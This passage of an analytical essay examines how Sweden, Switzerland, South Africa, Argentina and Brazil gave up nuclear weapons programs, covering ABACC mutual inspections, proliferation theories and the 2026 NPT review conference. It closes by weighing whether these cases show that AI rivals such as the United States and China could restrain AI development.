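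The 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil allows nuclear propulsion, which it treats as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Quadripartite Agreement applies "special procedures" to nuclear material while it is used for propulsion. Brazil must promise not to use the fuel for weapons, tell the IAEA its quantity and composition, and return it to normal safeguards afterwards. This is somewhat stricter than the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members, which lets a state remove material from safeguards entirely for non-explosive military use. No country without nuclear weapons has yet operated a nuclear-powered submarine under either rule.

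The dispute is about when the special procedures begin and end. They might apply only while the fuel is inside a submarine's reactor, or also cover the factory that makes the fuel and the site where it is stored. The longer the material is outside normal inspection, the more chances someone has to divert it. In December 2021 Brazil told the IAEA it wanted to negotiate the details, and in 2022 it made a first proposal, which Brazil and the IAEA were still discussing in 2024.

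Brazil plans to use low-enriched fuel, which it would have to enrich further for a bomb. That makes the exemption less dangerous than it would be with the weapons-grade fuel in American and British submarines. Inspectors could also measure and seal the fuel before it went into the reactor and account for it again when it came out. While the fuel was in the reactor, they would have to rely on the seals and on Brazil's word. The arrangement will also set a precedent for Australia, which needs a similar one because it is to receive nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain.

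### Undeclared sites and friendly inspectors

Neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed the Additional Protocol by the end of 2024. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further obligations under the NPT until the nuclear-armed states had made progress on disarmament. Supporters of the two countries' position add that both countries already admit a neighbour's inspectors, which hardly any other state does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, partly accepted this argument in 2011. It allowed countries that want to import enrichment or reprocessing technology to use a regional system such as ABACC as an interim substitute for the Additional Protocol.

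The argument is weaker when it comes to finding undeclared activity, the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. ABACC examines declared plants intensively, but more inspections at Resende would not uncover an undeclared workshop elsewhere in Brazil. Without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA confirms each year only that the two countries' declared material has remained in peaceful use. It does not conclude, as it eventually did for South Africa, that there is no undeclared material.

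This gap strengthens another objection, that two friendly countries might protect each other. Both benefit from ABACC's good reputation because it helps them resist outside demands. The agency's leaders are also on good terms with the institutions they inspect. In 2024 the secretary and deputy secretary were guests at a submarine launch and other events held by the Brazilian navy, which runs part of the country's enrichment work.

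Argentina and Brazil seem unlikely to conspire to hide a weapons program. If Brazil were building a bomb, Argentina would be among the countries with most to fear from it. They would also have to keep the secret through changes of government in both countries and deceive IAEA inspectors, who make their own measurements in the same plants.

It is easier to imagine Argentina not asking, as in 1986, when it did not press Brazil about the shafts at Cachimbo. Inspectors must now report what they find in declared plants, so a similar suspicion there would be harder to ignore. But if a rumour concerned an undeclared site, diplomats would again have to decide whether to press their neighbour. The IAEA would be more likely to follow it up, but it would have fewer rights of access than in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol.

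### Calls for a Brazilian bomb

Some Brazilian politicians now want to abandon these commitments. In October 2025 Kim Kataguiri, a member of the lower house from the Missão party, proposed a constitutional amendment to allow nuclear weapons for retaliation. Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026) explains that the amendment would revoke the decrees that brought the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, into Brazilian law. The president and Congress would both have to approve any weapons work. To pass, the amendment needs three fifths of the votes in each house of Congress in two rounds of voting. Brazil would also have to break or end its 1991 agreement with Argentina.

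Renan Santos, the party's presidential candidate, argued in a television interview on 26 August 2026 that Brazil needed nuclear weapons to protect its rare earths and other resources from foreign "greed". *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil* (Penteado and Moreira, 2026) reports that he said he did not mind breaking the country's commitments to ABACC and the NPT, and that he offered no scientific or economic study to support the plan. He also said that Brazil could not have a bomb within ten years and could not yet even do the research.

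The immediate response was mostly sceptical. Gallas pointed to the cost of a weapons program and the lack of an outside threat. In Band's *Brasil pode ser tornar um país armado de bombas atômicas?*, Professor Dawisson Belém disagreed with Santos about Brazil's abilities, saying that the country had the nuclear capacity but would face serious political consequences for using it militarily. Belém is probably closer to the truth about the material, because Brazil already has enrichment plants, which Sweden and Switzerland never had. Building a working weapon and a means of delivering it would take longer.

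Santos came fourth in the first round on 4 October, with 2,675,887 votes, or 2.24% (Europa Press, *El ultra Renan Santos, cuarto más votado en la primera vuelta presidencial*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79% (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, called for the result to be annulled.

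The vote for Santos is a poor measure of support for a bomb, since people choose a president for many reasons and some who voted for other candidates may like the idea. Flávio Bolsonaro's brother Eduardo, then a member of Congress, argued in 2019 that nuclear weapons guarantee peace. No candidate with a realistic chance of winning made the bomb a central promise, and ABACC continued its routine work. The committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement met in Rio nine days after the runoff.

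ABACC could not stop a future president who wanted a bomb, but it could make the attempt visible. Brazil would have to divert material that Argentine inspectors regularly measure, expel the inspectors or build a separate secret plant. Argentina and the rest of the world would quickly learn of an expulsion and would probably notice a large diversion. ABACC is least able to detect a secret plant.

### Could other rivals copy it?

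ABACC is still the only agency of its kind. When Dunlap interviewed two of its directors in 2014, they disagreed about whether that would change. Orpet Peixoto, a Brazilian, thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. His Argentine colleague, Fernández Moreno, was more doubtful that the early trust among engineers could be repeated elsewhere. Both agreed that ABACC had needed compatible nuclear technology, political and military trust, and two governments willing to accept strict inspections.

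Marzo adds that a regional inspectorate needs a firm legal basis, trained inspectors, methods compatible with the IAEA's, independence from governments, and steady political and financial support. ABACC is only partly independent, since the two governments nominate its commissioners and inspectors and fund it. It relies more on the two countries checking each other than on its independence from them.

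Dunlap notes that 114 countries have joined nuclear-weapon-free zones, while only two have joined ABACC. The directors took this as a sign that states would rather promise not to have nuclear weapons than accept demanding inspections. The comparison exaggerates states' reluctance to be inspected, because most of those countries have little nuclear industry for a neighbour to inspect, and the IAEA already covers what they have.

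The best-known nuclear rivalries are poor candidates for mutual inspection. Israel has nuclear weapons and Iran does not, while North Korea has them and South Korea does not. Mutual inspection works when each side opens the same kind of plant and expects the same reassurance. An unarmed state would gain little from checking an armed rival's civilian reactors, and the armed state would not open its weapons plants. ABACC has had a cooperation agreement with South Korea's nuclear control institute since 2006, but North Korea has shown no interest in anything similar.

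Dunlap suggests that India and Pakistan might be a better match because both have nuclear weapons. He regards their decades of coexistence as confidence building, though that is hard to accept after the air and missile strikes they exchanged in May 2025. They do have a modest foundation in their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992.

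Deciding what the inspectors would verify is harder. ABACC must account for all nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, because neither country may use any of it for a bomb. India and Pakistan would exclude the material in their weapons, so each could explain a shortage at a civilian plant by claiming that the material had moved to a military stock the other was not allowed to see. They could instead agree to stop producing fissile material for weapons and let each other's inspectors monitor their enrichment and reprocessing plants from then on. This would limit how far their arsenals could grow, and neither country would have to reveal what it already had. But they would have to open their most secret plants to each other, which Argentina and Brazil did only after they had stopped planning for war.

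## What the nuclear cases share and where they differ

The five countries got different distances towards a bomb, faced different rivals and stopped in different ways:

| Country | How far it got | Main rival, and whether it had nuclear weapons | Who decided | What took the bomb's place | How outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapon designs, but no plant to separate plutonium | Soviet Union: yes | Cabinet and parliament, through the budget | Conventional forces and presumed American protection | Inspections of imported material; archives opened decades later |
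| Switzerland | Studies, cost estimates and a small stock of uranium | Soviet Union: yes | Cabinet, after a scandal over aircraft | Armed neutrality, with hedging until 1988 | IAEA safeguards from 1978; internal files studied in the 1990s |
| South Africa | Six complete devices | Angola and Cuban troops: no, but the Soviet Union backed them | President de Klerk and a few advisers | Peace on its borders and a way out of isolation | IAEA investigation after the uranium had left the weapons |
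| Argentina | A secret enrichment plant, but no known weapons work | Brazil: no | Presidents Alfonsín and Menem | Mutual inspection | Presidential visits, then ABACC and the IAEA |
| Brazil | Enrichment plants and an air force test shaft | Argentina: no | President Collor, over parts of the military | Mutual inspection | Presidential visits, then ABACC and the IAEA |

None of these governments gave up a weapon it thought it needed to survive. Swedish officers probably assumed the United States would help them, and Swiss ministers never treated the bomb as urgent. The war in Angola was already ending when de Klerk ordered his review. Argentina and Brazil had stopped planning for war against each other before they let inspectors in.

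Most of these states also decided against nuclear weapons before they joined the NPT. Sweden refused to fund a bomb two years before it signed, and de Klerk ordered dismantlement more than a year before South Africa joined. Argentina and Brazil had run a joint inspection agency, ABACC, for several years before they joined. Switzerland is a partial exception, because its officers were still estimating the cost of 400 warheads the year before it signed.

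### Threats and protectors

The oldest explanation for the spread of nuclear weapons is that states build them when they are threatened and not otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the security model in 1996, when he compared it with explanations based on domestic politics and norms. On its own, it predicts too many nuclear powers, since South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany all faced serious threats but never built a bomb. T.V. Paul's *Power versus Prudence* (2000) adds that a bomb can make its owner less safe by driving away an ally or provoking a rival to arm. Erlander's change of mind fits this argument, since by 1961 he thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

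Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, also consider what other states would do. They argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if the extra security outweighs the burdens of the program, which requires a serious threat that no reliable ally protects it against. It has the opportunity if its adversaries would lose more by attacking the program than by living with the finished bomb. They would lose more in an attack if the state has a strong army or a powerful ally. A threatened state therefore gets the bomb only if it is strong compared with its enemies or has an ally that can shield the program but that it doesn't fully trust.

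To test this, Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, identified each state's adversaries and nuclear-armed allies. They then divided the state's score on a standard index of national power by the score of its adversaries, so that 1 means equal strength. Their entries for the five countries, and for five others that make useful comparisons, are:

| Country and period | Adversaries | Nuclear-armed ally | Relative strength | Built a bomb? |
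|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1954–69 | Soviet Union | United States (informal) | 0.02 | No |
| Switzerland, 1946–69 | Soviet Union | None | 0.01 | No |
| South Africa, 1969–79 | Angola | United States (informal) | 7.17 | Yes |
| Argentina, 1968–90 | None | – | – | No |
| Brazil, 1953–90 | None | – | – | No |
| India, 1954–74 | China, Pakistan | Soviet Union (informal) | 0.44 | Yes |
| Pakistan, 1972–90 | India | United States | 0.18 | Yes |
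| South Korea, 1959–76 | North Korea | United States | 1.65 | No |
| Taiwan, 1967–77 | China | United States | 0.05 | No |
| Libya, 1970–2003 | United States | None | 0.01 | No |

Sweden fits the theory if its leaders believed in American help, but Jonter could only infer that the officers did. Debs and Monteiro cite Sweden against Paul as a state that held back without a firm guarantee from an ally, yet they also list it as having a protector. Both can be true if informal protection was enough. But then the theory needs a threshold, set beforehand, for how much protection is enough, or it can explain either outcome.

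Switzerland had no ally and about a hundredth of Soviet strength, so the theory predicts that fear of a Soviet attack would have stopped its nuclear program. The program did end, but apparently for other reasons. The known record shows little sign that the Swiss feared an attack on the program. In 1957, Swiss officers worried instead that lacking the bomb would make their country a Russian target, and the government cut the work after the Mirage affair.

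Monteiro and Debs's theory fits South Africa better, since the country was far stronger than Angola and had lost faith in American support. They end the case in 1979, when they judge that South Africa had the bomb, so their data don't cover why it disarmed. The theory still fits the effect of the Cuban withdrawal, but not de Klerk's choice to destroy the weapons instead of storing them.

Monteiro and Debs find that neither Argentina nor Brazil faced an adversary. They point out that the two countries last fought in 1828 and that a nuclear weapon would have been no use in bargaining over a dam. Their book opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

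If Monteiro and Debs are right, Argentina and Brazil did not show restraint towards a dangerous rival, because neither had one. This view is closer to the truth than the common story of a nuclear arms race narrowly avoided, though it goes a little too far, given the war plans of the 1970s and the Brazilian flights over Pilcaniyeu in 1985. It also means that security concerns cannot explain why the two programs lasted for decades. Monteiro and Debs attribute the programs to a wish for technological independence and energy.

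### Economies, leaders and norms

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) attributes states' nuclear choices to domestic politics. Leaders who want foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would isolate their country, while leaders who shelter the economy from the world have less to lose. This fits Argentina and Brazil in 1990, under Menem and Collor, but not the steps the two countries took to improve relations in the 1980s. It also fails for Sweden and Switzerland, which depended on trade throughout the two decades they considered a bomb.

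South Africa only partly fits Solingen's argument. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, as she would expect of a leader who gives up the bomb. But she makes an exception for states that, like South Africa, already had nuclear weapons when they began to open up.

Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argues that leaders are most likely to want the bomb if they both fear a foreign enemy and are intensely proud of their nation. Argentina's leaders had plenty of pride but little fear of Brazil. Monteiro and Debs rely on Hymans's earlier research on Argentina, which concluded that its program "was not aimed at building nuclear weapons". A change of leader might also explain why South Africa disarmed under de Klerk and not under Botha. However, de Klerk took office after the Angola accords had made his position safer, so the effect of his personality is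 hard to separate from that of the accords. Sweden is the clearest case against the theory, because Erlander went from supporting the bomb to opposing it while he remained prime minister.

Hymans later gave a more mundane explanation, that bad management has made many nuclear programs very slow. Debs and Monteiro accept that this matters, because a slow program gives a threat more time to fade before the weapon is ready. In Sweden, reactor delays also gave the bomb's opponents time to win over the public.

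Maria Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) emphasises the growing belief that responsible states do without nuclear weapons. Robichaud, in Asterisk, thinks this norm may have mattered more than alliances, export controls or sanctions. Sweden's case supports this view most strongly, because public opinion there turned against the bomb before the NPT existed. In Switzerland in 1962, opponents of a proposed ban on nuclear weapons argued that a neutral country had to be strong, and voters sided with them. Argentina and Brazil rejected the NPT as discriminatory for more than twenty years and gave up nuclear explosives before joining it.

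Debs and Monteiro object that six of today's nine nuclear powers had the bomb before the NPT took effect in 1970, so a norm that developed around the treaty cannot explain who built one. This is a good objection to a general theory of proliferation but a weaker one to a theory of restraint, because the norm could still have made it easier for later governments to stop their programs, or embarrassing to restart them.

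### Pressure from the protector

Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American allies gave up nuclear weapons when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection and they depended on it too much to resist. South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest examples, because their enemies remained dangerous after they stopped. Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the United States' refusal to attack the Chinese program. It stopped under American pressure in 1977, tried again in 1987 after the United States had ended their defence treaty, and stopped again in 1988. South Korea stopped under American pressure in 1976 and has not built a bomb even though North Korea now has one. Both countries held back despite a severe threat, but American forces bore much of the risk.

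None of the five was so dependent, though Sweden came closest because it relied on American missiles and reactor fuel. Debs and Monteiro expect threats of abandonment to work only on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. They argue that strong allies can finish the bomb alone, so they need reassurance instead. South Africa's case supports this, because it was much stronger than Angola and kept building weapons under sanctions.

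Mehta (2020), in *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, a chapter of her book *Delaying Doomsday*, argues that rewards and threats from outsiders are both important. The United States offered Sweden cheap fuel and lifted nuclear sanctions on South Africa after it joined the NPT. The fuel offer helped close off Sweden's route to a bomb, but the lifting of sanctions became attractive to South Africa only once de Klerk had decided to end apartheid.

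A civilian nuclear industry can also give outsiders more influence over a state. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022), it makes the state better able to build a bomb, but it also draws attention to secret military work and makes sanctions more costly. Reactors that run on foreign fuel, for example, are clearly exposed to sanctions. Sweden and Switzerland would have put their power industries at risk by building weapons.

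A supplier has this influence only as long as it keeps supplying. When the United States refused to supply reactor fuel, it lost some of its leverage over South Africa and pushed Argentina to enrich uranium in secret. Levite gives the United States most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Asian cases support him more than South Africa and Argentina do.

### How many states stopped

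Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. Of the countries that explored the idea, 68% never acquired a weapon, compared with 41% of those that launched a program. Whether most states stopped therefore depends on whether a feasibility study counts as a start or only an organised program does. The number of programs is uncertain, and the summary of Bleek's paper on its co-publisher's website gives 16 instead of 17.

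Two other lists also contain 31 entries but count different things. Monteiro and Debs list 31 efforts by 27 countries, some of which tried twice. *Almost nuclear* (2015) finds that 31 countries had the ability to build a bomb at some point between 1939 and 2012, whatever their governments intended.

How many of the five cases count as nuclear weapons programs depends on the definition. One of the rules Jo and Gartzke use in their dataset is to find the year in which a state's highest decision maker authorised a nuclear weapons program. That rule alone would probably leave only South Africa, since no leader of the other four states is known to have approved a bomb. Here, organised work on a weapon is enough, so Sweden and Switzerland also count, and Brazil counts in part.

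The date when a country first had a nuclear weapon can also depend on the definition used. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which publishes a version of Bleek's data, counts a country as possessing nuclear weapons once it has a device it can deliver, even if it has not tested one. Monteiro and Debs date South Africa's bomb to 1979, but the device it had then was too heavy for an aircraft or missile to carry. They also date India's bomb to its 1974 test, although Jo and Gartzke write that India held back from making weapons until the late 1980s.

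It can also be too early to count a state as having stopped. On Monteiro and Debs's list, 16 countries ended at least one effort without building a weapon, but four of them (Australia, Iran, Taiwan and Yugoslavia) later started again. Mattiacci and Jones therefore treat giving up as one stage in a reversible process.

### The states that a study of restraint leaves out

A study of only the states that stopped can show what they had in common, but not whether those things made them stop, because states that built the bomb may have shared them too. All five countries had capable scientists, civilian reactors and some experience of American pressure, but so did India and Pakistan.

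Monteiro and Debs's list of 27 countries allows a rough check on the idea that American protection leads states to stop. Twelve had the United States as an ally during at least one of their efforts, and five of those built the bomb: Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Five of the other fifteen also built it, including the United States. Among countries that showed an interest in the bomb, then, having the United States as an ally made no obvious difference, though someone who studied only Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan would have concluded that it led states to stop.

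Debs and Monteiro would reply that an alliance has to be reliable, and that these five had reason to doubt theirs. This is plausible for France and Pakistan, but it is easier to call an alliance unreliable once the outcome is known. The check is also biased because it leaves out allies that felt safe enough never to explore the bomb, and American protection may have had its greatest effect on them.

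Threats are hard to study for a similar reason. Debs and Monteiro argue that a credible threat of attack or abandonment rarely has to be carried out or even spoken, because the other state expects it and gives up its program. That must sometimes be true, but an unspoken threat leaves little evidence, so a researcher could use it to explain almost any state's decision to stop.

The surviving evidence is also uneven. Sweden's work is well known because its regulator wanted to prove that the work had ended, whereas South Africa burned its policy papers and nuclear-armed states keep many of theirs secret. According to an event summary on the Wilson Center's *Explaining Nuclear Forbearance* page, earlier explanations of Sweden's decision relied heavily on secondary works in English. Levite (2019) warns that the study of nuclear reversal depends on good primary data. A theory may therefore seem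 to fit a country because the details that would contradict it are still in an archive.

India and Pakistan are the most important comparison for Argentina and Brazil, because they too were neighbours with rival programs outside the NPT. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear program if its conventional forces were adequate. Pakistan proposed mutual inspections in 1979, but India refused. The two had fought three wars by then, the last of which had split Pakistan in half. India also feared China, which had nuclear weapons and would not have been inspected. Argentina and Brazil had neither problem, so an inspection offer was not enough to produce an agency like ABACC between rivals with more to fear.

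### Dropping an option, destroying weapons and waiting for a rival

Sweden and Switzerland gave up the option of building nuclear weapons before they had any to destroy, and their governments could stop the work by refusing to fund it. Verification did not cause these decisions and could hardly confirm them at the time, because inspectors count nuclear material and most of the work was on paper. Inspection conditions on imported fuel and heavy water restricted Sweden's supply of material for a bomb but could not show whether its leaders had changed their minds.

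South Africa destroyed finished weapons. International inspectors arrived after the uranium was back in storage, so they confirmed a decision de Klerk had already carried out. The prospect of inspection may still have influenced him, because ending the country's isolation meant joining the NPT and accepting safeguards. But he planned to keep the weapons secret, so he did not disarm for the sake of having foreign inspectors verify it.

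Argentina and Brazil made their restraint conditional. Each agreed to inspections because the other did, and either can end the agreement if the other seriously breaks it. Inspections made a lasting mutual promise easier to accept, because each country now has a good chance of noticing if the other diverts declared material and so does not have to act on rumours. They were not what originally kept the two countries from building a bomb, since neither had built one during the years without inspectors.

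Kaplow (2022) found evidence that restraint works this way more generally. In data on weapons programs from 1968 to 2010, members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. He argues that each member is willing to comply only as long as the others do, and that a good record reassures them. ABACC's record fits this argument but is not a test of it, because nobody knows of a serious violation in either country. Argentina and Brazil might have kept their promises without inspectors.

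All three kinds of restraint can be undone. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* calls irreversible disarmament a fiction, because a state that has built a bomb from scratch can do so again. The cases differ in how long a reversal would take and who would notice. Sweden would first need a plant to make fissile material. South Africa would need much less time because it kept its weapons uranium, but the IAEA monitors it. Brazil already has enrichment plants, and Argentine inspectors visit them.

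Nobody attacked any of the five after they stopped, but Libya and Ukraine have given governments a reason to doubt that disarmament is safe. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 after months of NATO air strikes. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for aid and security assurances, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Both countries had less to give up than people now say. Libya never had a bomb, and by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning it was too weak and isolated to get one. Our World in Data does not count Ukraine as a nuclear-armed state because the country never had operational control of the warheads. Still, a government deciding whether to disarm may care more about what happened to these two countries than about such details.

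### The NPT after its third failed review

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their four-week 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without agreement on a final document, the third such failure in a row. They had failed in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russia had occupied.

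The main dispute this time was about Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice in less than a year, most recently from 28 February 2026, and had struck nuclear facilities under safeguards. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

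The draft had already shrunk from 13 pages to eight as Viet looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he removed or weakened, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, on promises not to use nuclear weapons first and on a pause in making fissile material for weapons. References to North Korea's program disappeared too. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers, which disagreed about much else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their resistance, along with the Iran war.

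Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate said it might make the review conferences irrelevant. But the treaty does not depend on a final document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that its legal obligations remain, and members have agreed to meet again in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the director of the Arms Control Association, finds that members still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

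The war may be a greater danger to the treaty than the missing document. The IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and two nuclear-armed states then bombed facilities that inspectors were supposed to monitor. Some governments may conclude that seeking the bomb invites an attack, while others may decide that only a finished bomb prevents one. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports both conclusions, because it implies that weak states without a protector will want nuclear weapons but have little chance of getting them.

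Among stronger states, doubts about American protection are the main source of pressure. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* attributes these doubts partly to the Trump administration's hostility to alliance commitments. Hvylya's *Nuclear Domino Effect* (2026) summarises an essay by the historian Hal Brands, who finds more intense debate about nuclear weapons in Sweden and Germany, and growing interest in nuclear-powered submarines in Japan and South Korea. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, discusses eight "threshold" states: South Korea, Japan, Ukraine, Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Australia and Germany. The list mixes very different countries and reflects a Russian view of which ones are dangerous.

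Debating nuclear weapons is far from starting a program, and such lists, including the CIA's from 1975, have usually named too many states. But many of the states that held back did so under American protection, and for decades they have not had to make that choice without it. Sweden, the only one of the five on Brands's list, has so far sought more protection from France rather than a bomb of its own.

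After the conference, Ireland published a statement on behalf of a group that includes Brazil and South Africa. The group said it had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", which had promised in 1968, as their side of the treaty bargain, to negotiate towards disarmament.

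## Whether these cases are evidence that AI rivals could hold back

Proposals to limit AI often meet the reply that competition makes restraint impossible. If the United States stopped, China would carry on, so neither can afford to stop. The nuclear cases support an answer in three steps:

1. If competition alone made restraint impossible, no state would ever give up a powerful technology while it had a rival.
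2. Some states have done so. Sweden dropped its bomb plans although the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.
3. Competition alone therefore doesn't make restraint impossible. Anyone who thinks rivals can't hold back on AI has to point to something else about AI or about the rivals.

Grace (2022) argued along these lines in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that worries about safety or ethics had slowed, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She also listed nuclear weapons, but added "or maybe these just aren't useful". In a similar survey four months earlier, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counted 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states had undertaken or considered, and noted that they abandoned most of them.

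In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) drew on such precedents to propose legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. He conceded in a footnote that the record "isn't great" for preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. His own example is that armies haven't bred cloned soldiers, which states chose not to do rather than being prevented from doing. The nuclear cases are similar, since most of the five governments had decided against the bomb before they joined the NPT.

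### "Never" and "unlikely here"

The nuclear cases can refute the claim that states never give up a powerful weapon while a rival has it. One counterexample is enough, and Sweden is a good one because it gave up its program even though nobody expected the Soviet Union to disarm in return.

The five cases don't rule out a narrower claim, that no state gives up a decisive technology when a dangerous rival is about to get it and no ally offers protection. None of the cases meets all of those conditions. Switzerland comes closest, but a few Swiss bombs would hardly have been decisive against the Soviet Union.

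The cases also cannot refute the claim that restraint is unlikely between the United States and China. That claim is a judgement of probability that depends on which past cases are comparable. By Bleek's count, 41% of the states that launched a nuclear weapons program never acquired a weapon they could deliver. But the five great powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council all built the bomb.

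### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works address four problems: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. They usually discuss the Manhattan Project, deterrence, arms control treaties and the IAEA. Hatz describes none that focuses on the states that gave up nuclear weapons programs.

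Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say the two technologies are too different. She argues that even if AI is very unlike a bomb, nuclear history can supply concepts and warnings, and can show that radical proposals were once seriously considered. That is fair, but nuclear history supports a forecast that AI rivals will hold back only if the conditions that led to restraint are present again.

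More than 60 specialists in nuclear policy, AI and national security discussed the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they found it informative but stressed that the technologies "fundamentally differ". Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them, while private companies lead AI research. The risks of AI are also spread across civilian and military life, and are uncertain, unlike the well-understood effects of a nuclear explosion. The participants doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the nonproliferation regime in one step, and thought small agreements were a more plausible start.

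Such differences weaken the argument from nuclear restraint only if they make rivals less likely to hold back. Several of them probably do.

### Commercial value

A government that limited AI would give up growth and tax revenue as well as a possible weapon, whereas a Swedish bomb would have earned no money. Eoin McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that nuclear weapons have only military uses, while AI is used throughout society. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

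The best reply comes from civilian technologies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even experiments. It gives a similar total for COVID-19 vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers. These are rough guesses, and much of the value would have gone to the public rather than to whoever did the work, whereas companies building AI expect to keep a good part of the profit.

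Unlike the nuclear programs, these civilian technologies promised profit, but none offered a military advantage over a rival, so there was no arms race. Human genetic modification comes nearest to combining profit with rivalry between countries. Grace notes that it could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. However, a country would have to wait about twenty years for genetically modified children to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a new model at once.

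Rivals could also limit some kinds of AI without giving up the rest. Sweden gave up the bomb and kept its reactors, and the NPT lets its members do the same. Aguirre would likewise keep what he calls "Tool AI" and forbid only systems that combine great autonomy, breadth and intelligence. Companies would give up less under this limit than under a ban on all AI, but still a lot, because they hope to replace workers with the systems it forbids.

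### Great powers and their protectors

The United States and China lead the world in AI, whereas the states that gave up nuclear weapons programs were middle powers. While those states were deciding, the leading powers were building arsenals. In 1946, when the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to a RAND study that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

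Great powers have sometimes restrained themselves. Maas mentions that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", weapons meant to spread radioactive material. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, but only after each had a large nuclear arsenal, and the United States left that treaty thirty years later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that it differs from the NPT, which contains a threat that already exists, because the draft is meant to stop one from arising. None of the five nuclear cases shows great powers preventing a threat that did not yet exist.

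Swedish officers could also presume that the United States would help protect Sweden, whereas neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally to rely on. But they need one less, because each has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that fell behind in AI would lose influence and income but could still retaliate.

This holds only if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. A government that believed this would see falling behind as a threat to its survival, which none of the five states faced when it gave up its nuclear weapons program.

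### Whether the technology is worth having

A few bombs may add little to a small country's security against a superpower, and they may make it a target. Erlander came to think so in Sweden, and South Africa's foreign ministry had similar doubts. On this view, the five states gave up something of little use to them, so their choice is not evidence of how rivals would treat a technology that could decide who dominates the world.

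Maas warns that once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume it was never worth pursuing. Sweden's military officers wanted nuclear weapons in the 1950s but lost much of their enthusiasm in the 1960s, as their judgement of the weapons' usefulness changed.

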